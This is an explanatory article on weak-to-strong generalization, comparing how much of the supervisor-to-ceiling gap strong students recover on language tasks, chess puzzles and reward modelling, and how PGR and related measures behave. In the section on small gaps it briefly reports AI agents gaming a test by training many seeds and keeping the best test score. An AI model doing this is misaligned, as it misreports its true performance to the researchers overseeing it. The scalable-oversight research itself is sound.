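# Why weak-to-strong gains differ between language tasks, chess and other tasks

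## How the experiments work and how a gain is measured

When a large AI model learns a task from a smaller, less accurate one, it often ends up better at the task than the model that taught it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named this weak-to-strong generalization in a 2023 paper of the same name. AI companies train their models partly on human judgements of which answers are good, and this works as long as people can tell. The paper was motivated by the prospect that models will come to do things people cannot evaluate, such as writing a million lines of very complicated code, which would make human supervision weak supervision. Nobody can test that situation yet, but anyone can run a version of it today by putting a small model in the human's place.

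How much the large model improves on its teacher depends heavily on the task. On language tasks, the OpenAI team's largest models typically recovered about half of the possible improvement. On chess puzzles, the share recovered shrank as model size increased. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the largest models recovered about a tenth. Researchers use "gain" for several different things, so it helps to know exactly what these numbers measure before asking why they differ.

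### Three training runs

The models in these experiments are pretrained, meaning they have already learned to predict text (or, for image models, to represent pictures) from a very large dataset. Fine-tuning then trains them briefly on labelled examples of one task, adjusting their parameters so that their outputs move closer to the labels. Each experiment requires three fine-tuning runs.

1. A small pretrained model trains on correct labels and becomes the *weak supervisor*. It then predicts answers for a fresh set of examples. These predictions are the *weak labels*.
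2. A larger pretrained model trains on the weak labels, without seeing any correct ones, and becomes the *strong student*.
3. Another copy of the larger model trains on correct labels. This is the *strong ceiling*, a stand-in for what the student could have reached with perfect supervision.

The researchers then score all three on the same test set, against correct labels. The method has hardly changed since, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same three steps.

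The supervisor labels fresh examples because a model is unusually accurate on examples whose answers it has already seen, so weak labels on its own training data would hide most of its mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore split each language dataset in half between the supervisor and the student, and kept related items, such as two questions about the same passage, in the same half. For chess, they used 50,000 puzzles for the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for the test.

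Weak labels can be soft or hard. A soft label is a set of probabilities, such as 0.8 for "true" and 0.2 for "false", so it conveys the supervisor's uncertainty to the student. A hard label keeps only the supervisor's top answer. The OpenAI team converted its 22 language datasets into two-way questions with balanced classes, so that guessing scores 50%, and used soft labels for them. For chess it used hard labels, each giving the single move that the supervisor rated most likely. For reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, the label was the supervisor's probability that the person preferred the second answer.

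The training procedures also differed. Students made up to two passes over the language data, five over the chess data and one over the reward-modelling data. Only the language runs could stop early, at the point where the student best matched held-out weak labels. Differences in results between the three families of tasks may therefore reflect the training procedure as well as the subject matter.

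Some experiments replace fine-tuning with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations while the model stays frozen. Probes are much faster to train. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues got better results from full fine-tuning, but the trends looked much the same. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from *naive fine-tuning*, which means training the student on weak labels with only the ordinary loss.

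### Why a student might copy its supervisor, and why it might not

It is not obvious that a student trained on weak labels should outperform its supervisor. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, measures how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the weak labels, so it is lowest when the student reproduces those labels exactly, including the mistakes. Nothing in the data marks which labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited training data, naive fine-tuning should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly and so get the same score. EleutherAI, an open-source research group that repeated the language experiments with public models, concludes that the whole effect depends on the student not being too good at reproducing the weak labels.

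In practice data and training time are limited, so the student mostly learns whatever requires the least change from its pretrained state. For example, a large language model has read an enormous number of film reviews and probably already has internal features that separate praise from complaint. A small adjustment is then enough to connect those features to the labels "favourable" and "unfavourable". The small supervisor may make mistakes because it relies on individual positive words and misreads sarcasm. The large model may have no existing feature that matches this pattern of errors, and learning it would take more training. On this view, the weak labels teach the student very little that is new and mainly indicate which task to do, out of those it could already do.

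EleutherAI puts the same idea in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rough rules than for the true rule, since the rough rules fit them perfectly. But the student starts with a higher prior on the true rule. Whether the student imitates the supervisor or generalizes depends on which is stronger, the evidence or the prior, and that can plausibly differ from task to task.

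Suppose a supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 test questions correctly. Its student answers 120 of the remaining 300 correctly, but gets 40 of the supervisor's 700 wrong. The student answers 780 correctly, so its accuracy is 78%, a gain of 8 percentage points over the supervisor. The gain is the supervisor's mistakes that the student avoided minus the correct answers it lost, as a share of all questions. A student that often disagrees with its supervisor therefore gains only if it avoids more mistakes than it introduces.

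### Three quantities called "gain"

The simplest measure is the *gain over the supervisor*, which is the student's score minus the weak supervisor's score, in percentage points. In the example above, the gain is 8.

A second measure is the student's score after training on weak labels minus its score before, which shows whether the training helped the student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports its results this way, averaged over 180 training runs (12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, with an added loss term that favours confident predictions). The larger models scored 75.1% before training. Compared with that score, their supervisors scored 4.1 points higher, the trained students 7.4 points higher and the ceilings 11.2 points higher. The students therefore gained 7.4 points over their own starting score but only 3.3 over their supervisors.

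The two measures can have opposite signs. Burns and colleagues found that some chess students with much weaker supervisors scored below the same model with no training on puzzles. Such a student can still beat its supervisor, so it would show a gain on one measure despite a loss on the other.

The third measure is the one Burns and colleagues introduced, the *performance gap recovered* or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

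PGR is the student's gain over its supervisor as a fraction of the largest gain that seemed possible. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as a model trained on correct labels. For the averages just quoted, PGR is 3.3 / 7.1, or about 46%.

PGR depends on the ceiling used to calculate it. A student could score higher than a model trained on correct labels, because the supervisor may know things that the larger model does not learn even from correct labels. *Great Models Think Alike* estimates that a student which combined both kinds of knowledge would reach 14.1 points above its starting score, compared with 11.2 for a model trained on correct labels. Using the higher ceiling lowers the share of the gap that the same students recovered from 46% to 33%.

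Theoretical papers add other definitions. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) studies tasks with numerical answers and defines the gain as the reduction in average squared error relative to the supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses PGR but also an "outperforming ratio", which compares the student with the same strong model fine-tuned directly on the small set of correct labels used to train the supervisor. This ratio helps someone with a few correct labels decide whether training a small supervisor first is better than using the labels directly.

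PGR is the same whether it is computed from accuracy or error rate, because switching between them flips the sign of both differences in the fraction. Using a different kind of score does change it. EleutherAI computes PGR from ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so its values are not directly comparable with PGRs computed from accuracy.

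### Two students of one supervisor

A small image experiment by Burns and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure matters. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the task was ImageNet, in which a model must name the main object in a photograph. The students were two much better image models, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/8, both pretrained with DINO, a method that uses no labels. The team had AlexNet label 40,000 images, trained a linear probe on each student's frozen representations with those labels, and tested the students on 10,000 other images. The ceilings are the same two models with probes trained on correct labels.

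| | ResNet-50 student | ViT-B/8 student |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (AlexNet) | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Strong ceiling | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Gain over the supervisor | 4.1 points | 7.6 points |
| PGR | about 58% | about 42% |

In the same four training runs, the ViT-B/8 gained nearly twice as many points as the ResNet-50 but recovered a clearly smaller share of its gap, because its gap was much larger. Its ceiling is 18.3 points above AlexNet, compared with 7.1 for the ResNet-50.

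Both measures are valid. The ViT-B/8 is plainly the better result for someone who wants an accurate classifier. But if the question is how much poor labels hurt performance, the ViT-B/8 scored 10.7 points lower with them than with correct labels, while the ResNet-50 scored only 3.0 points lower, so the larger model made worse use of its supervision relative to its ability. There is no gain over the student's own starting point to report here, because the pretrained models could not name objects before the probes were trained.

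A quantity proposed to explain why gains differ could therefore predict gains in points quite well but fail to predict PGR, or the other way round. Anyone who claims to predict "the gain" needs to say which measure they mean.

### When the gap is small

Dividing by the gap also magnifies sampling error, especially when the gap is small. An accuracy of around 60% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about half a point, from the luck of which images are in the test. A half-point error in the student's score would move the PGR of the ResNet-50 by about 7 percentage points and that of the ViT-B/8 by less than 3. If the ceiling were only one point above the supervisor, the same error would move PGR by 50 percentage points.

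Chance variation in the supervisor's and the ceiling's scores adds to this uncertainty. If we treat the three scores as independent, the standard error of PGR is roughly 8 percentage points for the ResNet-50 and 3 for the ViT-B/8. These estimates are somewhat too high, because all three scores come from the same images and part of the variation cancels. Still, the ResNet-50's lead in PGR (58% against 42%) is less certain than the ViT-B/8's 3.5-point lead in plain accuracy.

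PGR stops being meaningful when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small enough. EleutherAI left four of its 25 datasets out of its results because the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999. On some tasks the supervisor beats the ceiling, which makes the denominator negative. A student better than both would then get a negative PGR. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases and reports a dash instead.

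A negative PGR can also be genuine. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the supervisor labeled images unlike those it had trained on, and the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of image corruption from ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately degraded ImageNet pictures.

Burns and colleagues report the median PGR across their language tasks, which a few extreme values barely affect. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project in which AI agents searched for better training methods, chose their pair of models partly because the performance gap between them was substantial. Some of the agents exploited luck by training many copies of a model with different random seeds and keeping whichever scored best on the test. A comparison of PGR across tasks needs to include the size of each task's gap, since part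 of the spread may come from tasks where the gap was small.

### Wrong answers in the test set

Test labels are not always correct. For example, people disagree about which chatbot answer is better, so some of the "correct" labels in a reward-modelling test are bound to be doubtful. Doubtful labels affect gains measured in points very differently from gains measured by PGR.

Take a task with two possible answers and suppose that a fraction $e$ of the test labels has been flipped at random, with $e$ below one half. Consider a model whose true accuracy is $a$. When the model is right, which happens with probability $a$, the test counts it as right only if the label was not flipped, so with probability $1-e$. When the model is wrong, the test counts it as right only if the label was flipped, with probability $e$. The measured accuracy is therefore

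$$a' = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) gives a version for any number of classes, which reduces to this formula when there are two.

Subtracting one measured accuracy from another cancels the constant $e$ and leaves the true difference multiplied by $1-2e$. Gains in points therefore shrink by this factor, but PGR does not change, because the factor appears in both its numerator and its denominator.

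Suppose the supervisor is truly right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%. If a quarter of the test labels are flipped, their measured scores are 60%, 65% and 70%. The student's gain over the supervisor falls from 10 points to 5, but PGR stays at 50%. Even a flawless model would score only 75% on this test.

So random errors in the test labels can make a task's gains in points look small, but they cannot by themselves produce a low PGR. They therefore cannot alone explain the low PGR in reward modelling, though other label errors might. The derivation covers only the test set, and errors in the training labels change the models themselves. It also assumes that the errors are random. If human raters systematically prefer longer answers, a model can learn that preference, and the errors then no longer affect all three models equally. Random test errors also shrink the gap,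 which makes an estimate of PGR from a finite test set less precise, though the estimate's expected value hardly changes.

### Explaining a gain and predicting it

The questions are why gains are large on some tasks and small on others, and whether this can be predicted. Burns and colleagues could not explain why naive fine-tuning did so much better on language datasets than on reward modelling, and listed this among their open problems. The differences remain even with better training methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a method that the company's AI agents developed on chat-preference data, where it reached a PGR of 0.97. On two new tasks, the same method scored 0.94 for checking mathematical answers and 0.47 for checking computer code.

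A quantity that predicts the gain beforehand would have to be computed from the supervisor, the untrained student and unlabelled examples. PGR itself doesn't qualify, because it requires a ceiling, and a ceiling requires correct labels, which are missing in the situation the experiments are meant to imitate. A quantity that researchers can compute only after training the student may still explain the gain, but it can't predict it beforehand. A quantity might also correctly rank several students of one supervisor on a single task, as one could try to do with the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B/8, without indicating whether chess or film reviews will yield the larger gain.

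## Results in language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues announced their results on 14 December 2023, and the figures below describe OpenAI's models of that time. Every supervisor, student and ceiling model came from the GPT-4 family, a series of pretrained language models that share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" model in the paper is a small member of this series, not GPT-2 itself.

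The team trained students of many sizes on labels from supervisors of many sizes. In all three families of tasks, almost every student beat its supervisor. The families differed in how much of the gap the students closed and in whether bigger students closed more or less of it.

### Language tasks

The 22 language datasets cover subjects including ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. The team turned each multiple-choice question into yes-or-no questions by pairing it with each candidate answer and having the model judge whether that answer was correct.

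Median PGR was above 20% even when a very weak supervisor labelled data for a student many orders of magnitude larger. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

A larger student usually has a higher ceiling, and therefore a wider gap to close, so it would end up better than a smaller one even if PGR stayed constant. For example, suppose a supervisor scores 65%, and the ceilings are 80% for a medium-sized student and 90% for a large one. If each student recovers 40% of its gap, the medium one scores 71% and the large one 75%. On the language tasks, PGR also rose with student size.

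The figure of "about half" is probably best read as typical of the largest students across a range of supervisors, with clearly lower PGR where the gap between supervisor and student was widest. Burns and colleagues give the figure in their introduction for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor, but later report a median PGR of only about 25% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor. They also report that an added loss term, which favours confident predictions even where these contradict the weak labels, raised that 25% to nearly 80%. The introduction gives the same 80% for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor, so the two passages may well describe the same pair of models, despite giving naive PGRs of a half and a quarter.

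### Chess puzzles

The chess puzzles come from lichess.org. The model reads the moves of a game as text, up to the position where the puzzle starts, and writes the next move. It scores a point only if that move matches the first move of the listed solution. The puzzles vary a lot in difficulty. For example, the answer to one rated 695 is a queen capture with check, while the answer to one rated 2253 is a queen move that neither captures nor gives check.

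On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and using a far larger student barely changed accuracy. PGR rose substantially with supervisor size and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on language tasks it rose.

PGR can fall without the score falling. If the supervisor solves 30% of puzzles and the student 36%, PGR is 30% when the ceiling is 50%, and 12% when the ceiling is 80%. The student gains 6 points in both cases, but a larger model has more to gain. However, the team says that the accuracy curves bend and may show "inverse scaling", where larger students score lower in absolute terms.

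Scoring by exact match also counts some good chess moves as mistakes. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) ran a chess engine on Lichess puzzles where a weak model's move differed from the listed answer but a separate network had rated it trustworthy. The engine often rated the weak model's move higher than the listed answer. This problem has no real counterpart in the language questions, which have only two possible answers.

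### Reward modelling

Once a reward model has learned to predict which answers people prefer, a chatbot trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the notation of *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which studies weak-to-strong training of such models, a reward model assigns a single number $r(x, y)$ to an answer $y$ given a prompt $x$. OpenAI's models turn two such numbers into a predicted preference:

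$$P(\text{second answer preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_2) - r(x, y_1)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The model only has to predict which of the two answers is better, not how good either one is in absolute terms.

In reward modelling, PGR was usually around 10%. It almost never exceeded 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size, and larger students did no better. Burns and colleagues say in their announcement that the added loss term, which worked well on language tasks, "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

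These differences are tiny in terms of accuracy. Burns and colleagues plotted all the reward-modelling results, including the ceilings, on an axis from about 60% to 72%. Even if a supervisor and a ceiling were at opposite ends of that axis, recovering 10% of the gap would add only 1.2 points. With a more realistic gap of 8 points, a half-point error in the student's measured accuracy would shift PGR by about 6 percentage points. Any single reward-modelling PGR is therefore quite uncertain. The overall result is much more solid, because many different pairs of models all had low PGRs.

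### Three tasks, three protocols

The team changed much more than the subject matter when it moved from one family to the next. The table sets out the differences.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 22 public datasets, summarised by the median | One public set of puzzles | A mixture of OpenAI's proprietary comparison data |
| What the model produces | One of two classes | A move, written as text | A score for each of two answers |
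| Accuracy from guessing | 50% | Close to 0% | 50% |
| Weak labels | Soft | Hard | Soft |
| Training data for supervisor and student | Half of each dataset each | 50,000 puzzles each | Half of the comparisons each |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | Yes, by accuracy on held-out weak labels | No | No |
| Related pretraining | Probably similar questions in ordinary text | Games by players rated 1800 or higher | None that the team names |
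| Student in the headline comparison | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-level model |

Several of these differences could plausibly affect the gain, including the labels. A weak chess supervisor can be wrong on most puzzles, whereas a supervisor that beats guessing on balanced two-way questions is right more often than wrong. The chess supervisor's hard labels also don't show how unsure it was. The student then makes five passes over these labels, so poor results would not be surprising, whatever the student knew about chess.

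Pretraining is another complication. GPT-4's pretraining data included records of chess games in the same text format as the puzzles, but the moves people played are often not the best ones. A student model has therefore already been trained extensively to predict a decent player's next move, a task closely related to finding the best move in a puzzle but slightly different from it.

The three results rest on different numbers of datasets. The language figure is a median over 22 datasets, which hides both the poor and the good results. Chess is a single dataset, and reward modelling is effectively one too. Comparing the three "families" therefore means comparing a typical language dataset with a single example of each of the other two.

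### Stopping at the right moment

The team did measure the effect of one part of the protocol, when training stops. On reward modelling, accuracy on correct labels typically rose throughout training if the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor. If the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first but began to fall well before the end of a single pass through the training data.

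The student learns the general pattern of the supervisor's mistakes and applies it to new examples. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, where a model memorises examples it has seen several times, because every example is new during a first pass.

To see how much this costs, Burns and colleagues looked back over each training run, found the point where the student did best on correct labels, and computed PGR there. This is cheating, as they say themselves, because it uses the correct labels. But it does give an idea of what ideal stopping could achieve:

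- On language tasks, the best point had a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than the end of training, and about 10 points higher than the point where the student best matched held-out weak labels.
- On reward modelling, the best point was about 5 points higher than the end of training.

Subtracting the two language figures suggests that stopping early on weak labels, the rule the team used for language tasks, gained roughly 5 points over not stopping early. The estimate is rough because differences between medians don't have to add up exactly.

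The stopping rule doesn't appear to explain why reward modelling did so much worse than language. Without early stopping, the language result would drop by about 5 points. With ideal stopping, the reward-modelling result would rise by about 5. Making both changes, the combination most favourable to reward modelling, would shrink the difference from around 40 points to around 30. Using ideal stopping for both families would make the difference slightly larger, because it would improve the language result more.

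The 5 points for reward modelling may also be partly due to chance. Accuracy measurements during training are noisy, so the highest of many is likely to be an overestimate, and the team warns that its best accuracies may be slightly too high for this reason. With a gap of 8 points, overestimating accuracy by half a point would account for the whole measured improvement.

The paper gives this comparison for language and reward modelling but not for chess, where it might matter most because students trained longest and on hard labels. If overfitting in chess is also worst for large gaps between supervisor and student, it would produce the observed fall in PGR as the student grows. However, larger chess students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

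Theoretical work gives some reason to think that the best time to stop training depends on the task. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyses a simplified model of weak-to-strong training and proves that, when data are abundant, the gain can appear early, while the training loss is still large. A student stopped at that point fits every correctly labelled training example, but further training can make it generalize poorly.

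The proof in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) covers one kind of task at a time. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) covers tasks with several components, in networks simple enough to analyse exactly. There too, an early-stopped student beats its teacher, and prolonged training removes the gain. But the paper gives two examples where different components need incompatible stopping times, so no single stopping point captures the full improvement. If real language models behave similarly, training for the same number of passes on every task would not make the comparison between tasks fair.

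### Training through intermediate models

Chess PGR was high for small gaps between supervisor and student and low for large ones, so the team tried replacing one large step with several small ones, a method called bootstrapping. The original supervisor labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labelled puzzles for a larger one, and so on. Each chain had two intermediate models before the final student, and each step used a new set of 50,000 puzzles.

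Bootstrapping improved PGR on chess, most of all for the largest students. The accuracy curves had flattened with naive training as the gap between teacher and student grew, but they kept rising with bootstrapping. In preliminary experiments, the team saw only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues conjecture that the results differ because PGR fell as the gap widened only in chess. It rose or stayed roughly constant in the other two families, so several small steps would have no advantage over a big one.

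The conjecture is reasonable, but the arithmetic is less clear-cut. Write $s_i$ for the score of the $i$-th model in the chain, $c_i$ for its ceiling and $p$ for the PGR of each step. Then

$$s_{i+1} = s_i + p\,(c_{i+1} - s_i)$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 20%, the next three models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%, and PGR is 10% for a step of any size. Going directly to the largest model gives 26%. Bootstrapping through all three models gives 22%, then 25.8%, then 31.2%, an overall PGR of about 19%. So bootstrapping should be worthwhile even when PGR is constant, because each step recovers part of the gap that earlier steps left.

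One possible reason the chain did not help reward modelling is that the improvement was too small to see. With a supervisor at 62% and ceilings of 65%, 68% and 71%, the same calculation gives 62.9% for the direct jump and 63.7% for the chain, a difference of less than one point. Another possible reason is that PGR does not stay constant along a chain. An intermediate model has inherited some of the original supervisor's mistakes, and the next student may find those easier to copy than the mistakes of a supervisor trained on correct labels. The preliminary experiments are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

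### Students that would have done better untrained

Another odd result in chess is that some students with much weaker supervisors failed to match the *zero-shot* score, which is the score of a pretrained model with no further training. Because the pretraining data included chess games, the team could measure this score by giving the model the moves of a game and letting it continue. The zero-shot score improves with model size.

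A supervisor might solve 10% of chess puzzles, while a large model solves 35% untrained and 60% after training on correct labels. If training on weak labels brings the large model down to 20%, its PGR is (20 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 20%. The PGR is positive even though the model now solves fewer puzzles than it did untrained.

So a low PGR in chess can mean either that the weak labels failed to bring out what the student knew or that they lowered its score from a higher starting point. Fine-tuning on correct labels may also lower scores, since models that the team fine-tuned on correctly labelled easy puzzles did no better than untrained ones on the hardest puzzles, and sometimes slightly worse.

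### Chess and preference data under other protocols

Uzunoğlu and colleagues later trained open models on Lichess puzzles under a different protocol, again using single moves as weak labels. Their students learned from 50,000 puzzles through LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They report "recovery", which uses the untrained model's score as its baseline. The PGRs below come from their accuracies for training on randomly chosen weak labels.

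| Supervisor | Student | Supervisor's score | Student's score | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-1B | 28.5% | 34.7% | 37.7% | 67% |
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-7B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 52.9% | 35% |
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 54.5% | 38% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B | 6.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 46% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 22.1% | 23.0% | 94% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | 6.9% | 27.0% | 36.3% | 68% |
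| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | 6.9% | 33.7% | 37.0% | 89% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 39.9% | 95% |

The OLMo2 results somewhat resemble OpenAI's, with a high PGR when supervisor and student are the same size and a lower one when the student is larger. The Qwen3 results are very different. A supervisor that solved about 7% of puzzles produced a student that solved 38%, nearly as many as the same model trained on correct answers. Chess evidently has no characteristic PGR, and a student can gain a lot even when most of its labels are wrong.

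A likely reason is that the Qwen3 students all scored 0.0% before training, whereas OpenAI's untrained models were already a strong baseline. Much of what the Qwen3 students learned may have been how to answer in the required form, and a bad move in correct notation shows that form as well as a good one does. Their ceilings were also low. If something other than label quality was limiting the 14B model to about 40%, better labels could not have helped it much.

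Bootstrapping with random weak labels raised the 14B model's score only from 38.1% to 39.1%, which makes sense if little was left to recover.

PGR also depends heavily on the amount of training data. With correct labels, Qwen3-4B solved 1.6% of test puzzles after training on 1,000 examples, 4.0% after 5,000 and 28.4% after 10,000. At 5,000 examples, this ceiling is below the supervisor's 6.9%, so PGR is meaningless, but with more examples the same models can yield a high PGR on the same task.

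For preference data, the most useful comparison comes from Wen and colleagues, because they used the same format and the same pair of models for three tasks. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. The tasks were judging which chat answer is better, checking mathematical solutions and checking computer code, all as two-way classification. Before AI agents worked on the problem, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Most of the baselines also reached only about 0.2 on mathematics and code.

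With the format held fixed, preference data no longer stands out as unusually bad. This evidence is limited because the researchers deliberately made all three tasks hard, and part of each test set came from different data than the training set. But it suggests that some of the contrast in OpenAI's study came from comparing preference data with easier language tasks.

The agents later reached much higher PGRs on the chat data, but these gains may not carry over to production systems. When the researchers adapted one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, to helpfulness preferences with Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. They attributed this to the base model's preferences between answers, which were too weak a signal, at least as they had extracted them.

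### Why the study cannot separate task from protocol

OpenAI's study pairs each family of tasks with one protocol. Chess always uses hard labels and five passes, and reward modelling always uses one pass and no early stopping. Because task family and protocol always change together, more data of the same kind cannot show which one causes the differences in results. The team added more model sizes, which makes each family's curve more precise but does not help explain why the curves differ.

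Separating the effects of task and protocol would require testing each task under the other's protocol. One could turn the chess puzzles into two-way questions, by asking whether a given move is the best one in a position, and train with soft labels and early stopping as on the language tasks. Or one could train on the language datasets for five passes with hard labels. If PGR still fell with student size on two-way chess, that would be good evidence that the trend comes from chess itself. If the language results started to look like the chess results, the protocol would be the better explanation. The first experiment would also change the task a little, because recognising a good move is easier than finding one, so it probably makes sense to do both.

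The improved methods don't solve this problem, because a different method worked best in each task family. The best results came from an added confidence term on language tasks, bootstrapping on chess, and, on reward modelling, first training the student to generate text like the conversations in the dataset. The confidence term, as designed, requires knowing roughly how the examples divide between classes, which is practical for two classes but not for all possible chess moves.

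Burns and colleagues leave open what accounts for the difference under naive fine-tuning between "the relatively strong results on NLP datasets" (the language tasks) and "the relatively poor results with reward models". In the 2024 conference version of the paper, they suggest that pretrained models may have no natural representation of the task of comparing two answers. On that view, the poor result would have more to do with what the student knew before fine-tuning than with how the team trained it.

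## Variation between datasets and in later experiments

OpenAI's figure for language tasks is a median over 22 datasets, so half of them did no better than that. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives an idea of how much worse a dataset can do. Its team trained Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on weak labels for three of the 22. SciQ contains school science questions, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA tests commonsense understanding of short stories. The team turned all three into balanced two-way questions and ran everything twice, once with GPT-2 as the supervisor and once with the much better Qwen-1.8B. These are the results for naive fine-tuning:

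| Dataset | Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Student's score | Ceiling | Gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 13.2 | 46% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 1.0 | 4% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 4.8 | 21% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 4.3 | 45% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% | 1.9 | 18% |
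| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 2.2 | 21% |

The three GPT-2 supervisors were almost equally accurate and the ceilings were similar, yet the student recovered 46% of the gap on SciQ and almost nothing on BoolQ. The datasets ranked in the same order with the better supervisor. On SciQ and CosmosQA, PGR barely changed, although the supervisor improved by 19 and 12 points. So, at least for this student, PGR seems to depend on something about the dataset.

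The effect of a training method also varies with the dataset and the supervisor. With GPT-2 as supervisor, the added loss term that favours confident predictions raised PGR on SciQ from 46% to 61% but lowered it on BoolQ from 4% to −11%. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, the same term raised PGR on BoolQ from 18% to 33%.

### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI covered many more datasets with a single pair of models. Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) supervised Llama 3 8B (eight billion). The 25 datasets were OpenAI's 22, with SciQ counted twice (with and without a supporting passage), and two others. The models made three passes over the data, and the student stopped at the point where it best matched held-out weak labels. EleutherAI used the confidence term by default, so its main result does not come from strictly naive fine-tuning.

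PGR was above zero on every dataset apart from the four with near-perfect scores. This is strong evidence that students usually beat their supervisors on language tasks, but the size of the gain varied a lot between datasets.

Oddly, one of the four saturated datasets was OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the original four-option version, and their Qwen3-0.6B chose the right option only 47.8% of the time after training on correct labels. It trained on at most 2,000 labelled questions, but that seems unlikely to account for the whole difference. The saturated two-way version is probably much easier, perhaps because the conversion left some clue to the answer. Results reported on "OpenBookQA" in two papers can therefore come from quite different tasks.

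EleutherAI also tried to increase the gains, mostly without success. The confidence term beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the term made no difference, it would do this well by chance only about 1% of the time. But a paired t-test, which also accounts for the size of each difference, gave p = 0.135, so the term probably helped slightly on most datasets and hurt by more on a few.

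In another experiment, the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model learned from the new labels. If the first student has already corrected some of the supervisor's mistakes, the second copy keeps those corrections even if it imitates the new labels perfectly. Two rounds of this didn't consistently improve on the first student.

### Probes that win on a few datasets

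The probe experiments are more interesting, because a probe can only use what the student's activations already contain. EleutherAI took activations from the middle of Llama 3 8B and fitted two kinds of probe to the weak labels. One was a regularized linear probe. The other was a nearest-neighbour probe, which finds the 50 training examples with the most similar activations and averages their labels. The team then used the probes in three ways:

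- as classifiers, in place of a fine-tuned student
- as filters, dropping the 10% or so of training examples where the probe disagreed most with the weak label
- as labellers, training the student on the probe's predictions instead of the supervisor's

All three probes did poorly on many datasets compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, and some PGRs were so low that EleutherAI cut them off its graph. On a few datasets the probes beat the fine-tuned student. Changing the settings did not fix the poor performance. Averaging over more neighbours gradually improved results on some datasets but steadily worsened them on most.

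Filtering and relabelling both rely on the probe being more trustworthy than the supervisor when the two disagree. That presumably holds on some tasks but not others, and we can't tell which from the weak labels.

### Why each task needs a trusted check

EleutherAI concludes that anyone supervising a superhuman model would need the equivalent of a validation set for each task, with answers more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

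Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 two-way questions correctly, and its student agrees with it on 84. If the student is right on 12 of the 16 disagreements, it scores 78. If it is right on only 4, it scores 62. Agreement with the weak labels is 84% in both cases, so no amount of weakly labelled data can distinguish the two students. Past success on other tasks doesn't help much either when methods that work on one dataset fail on the next.

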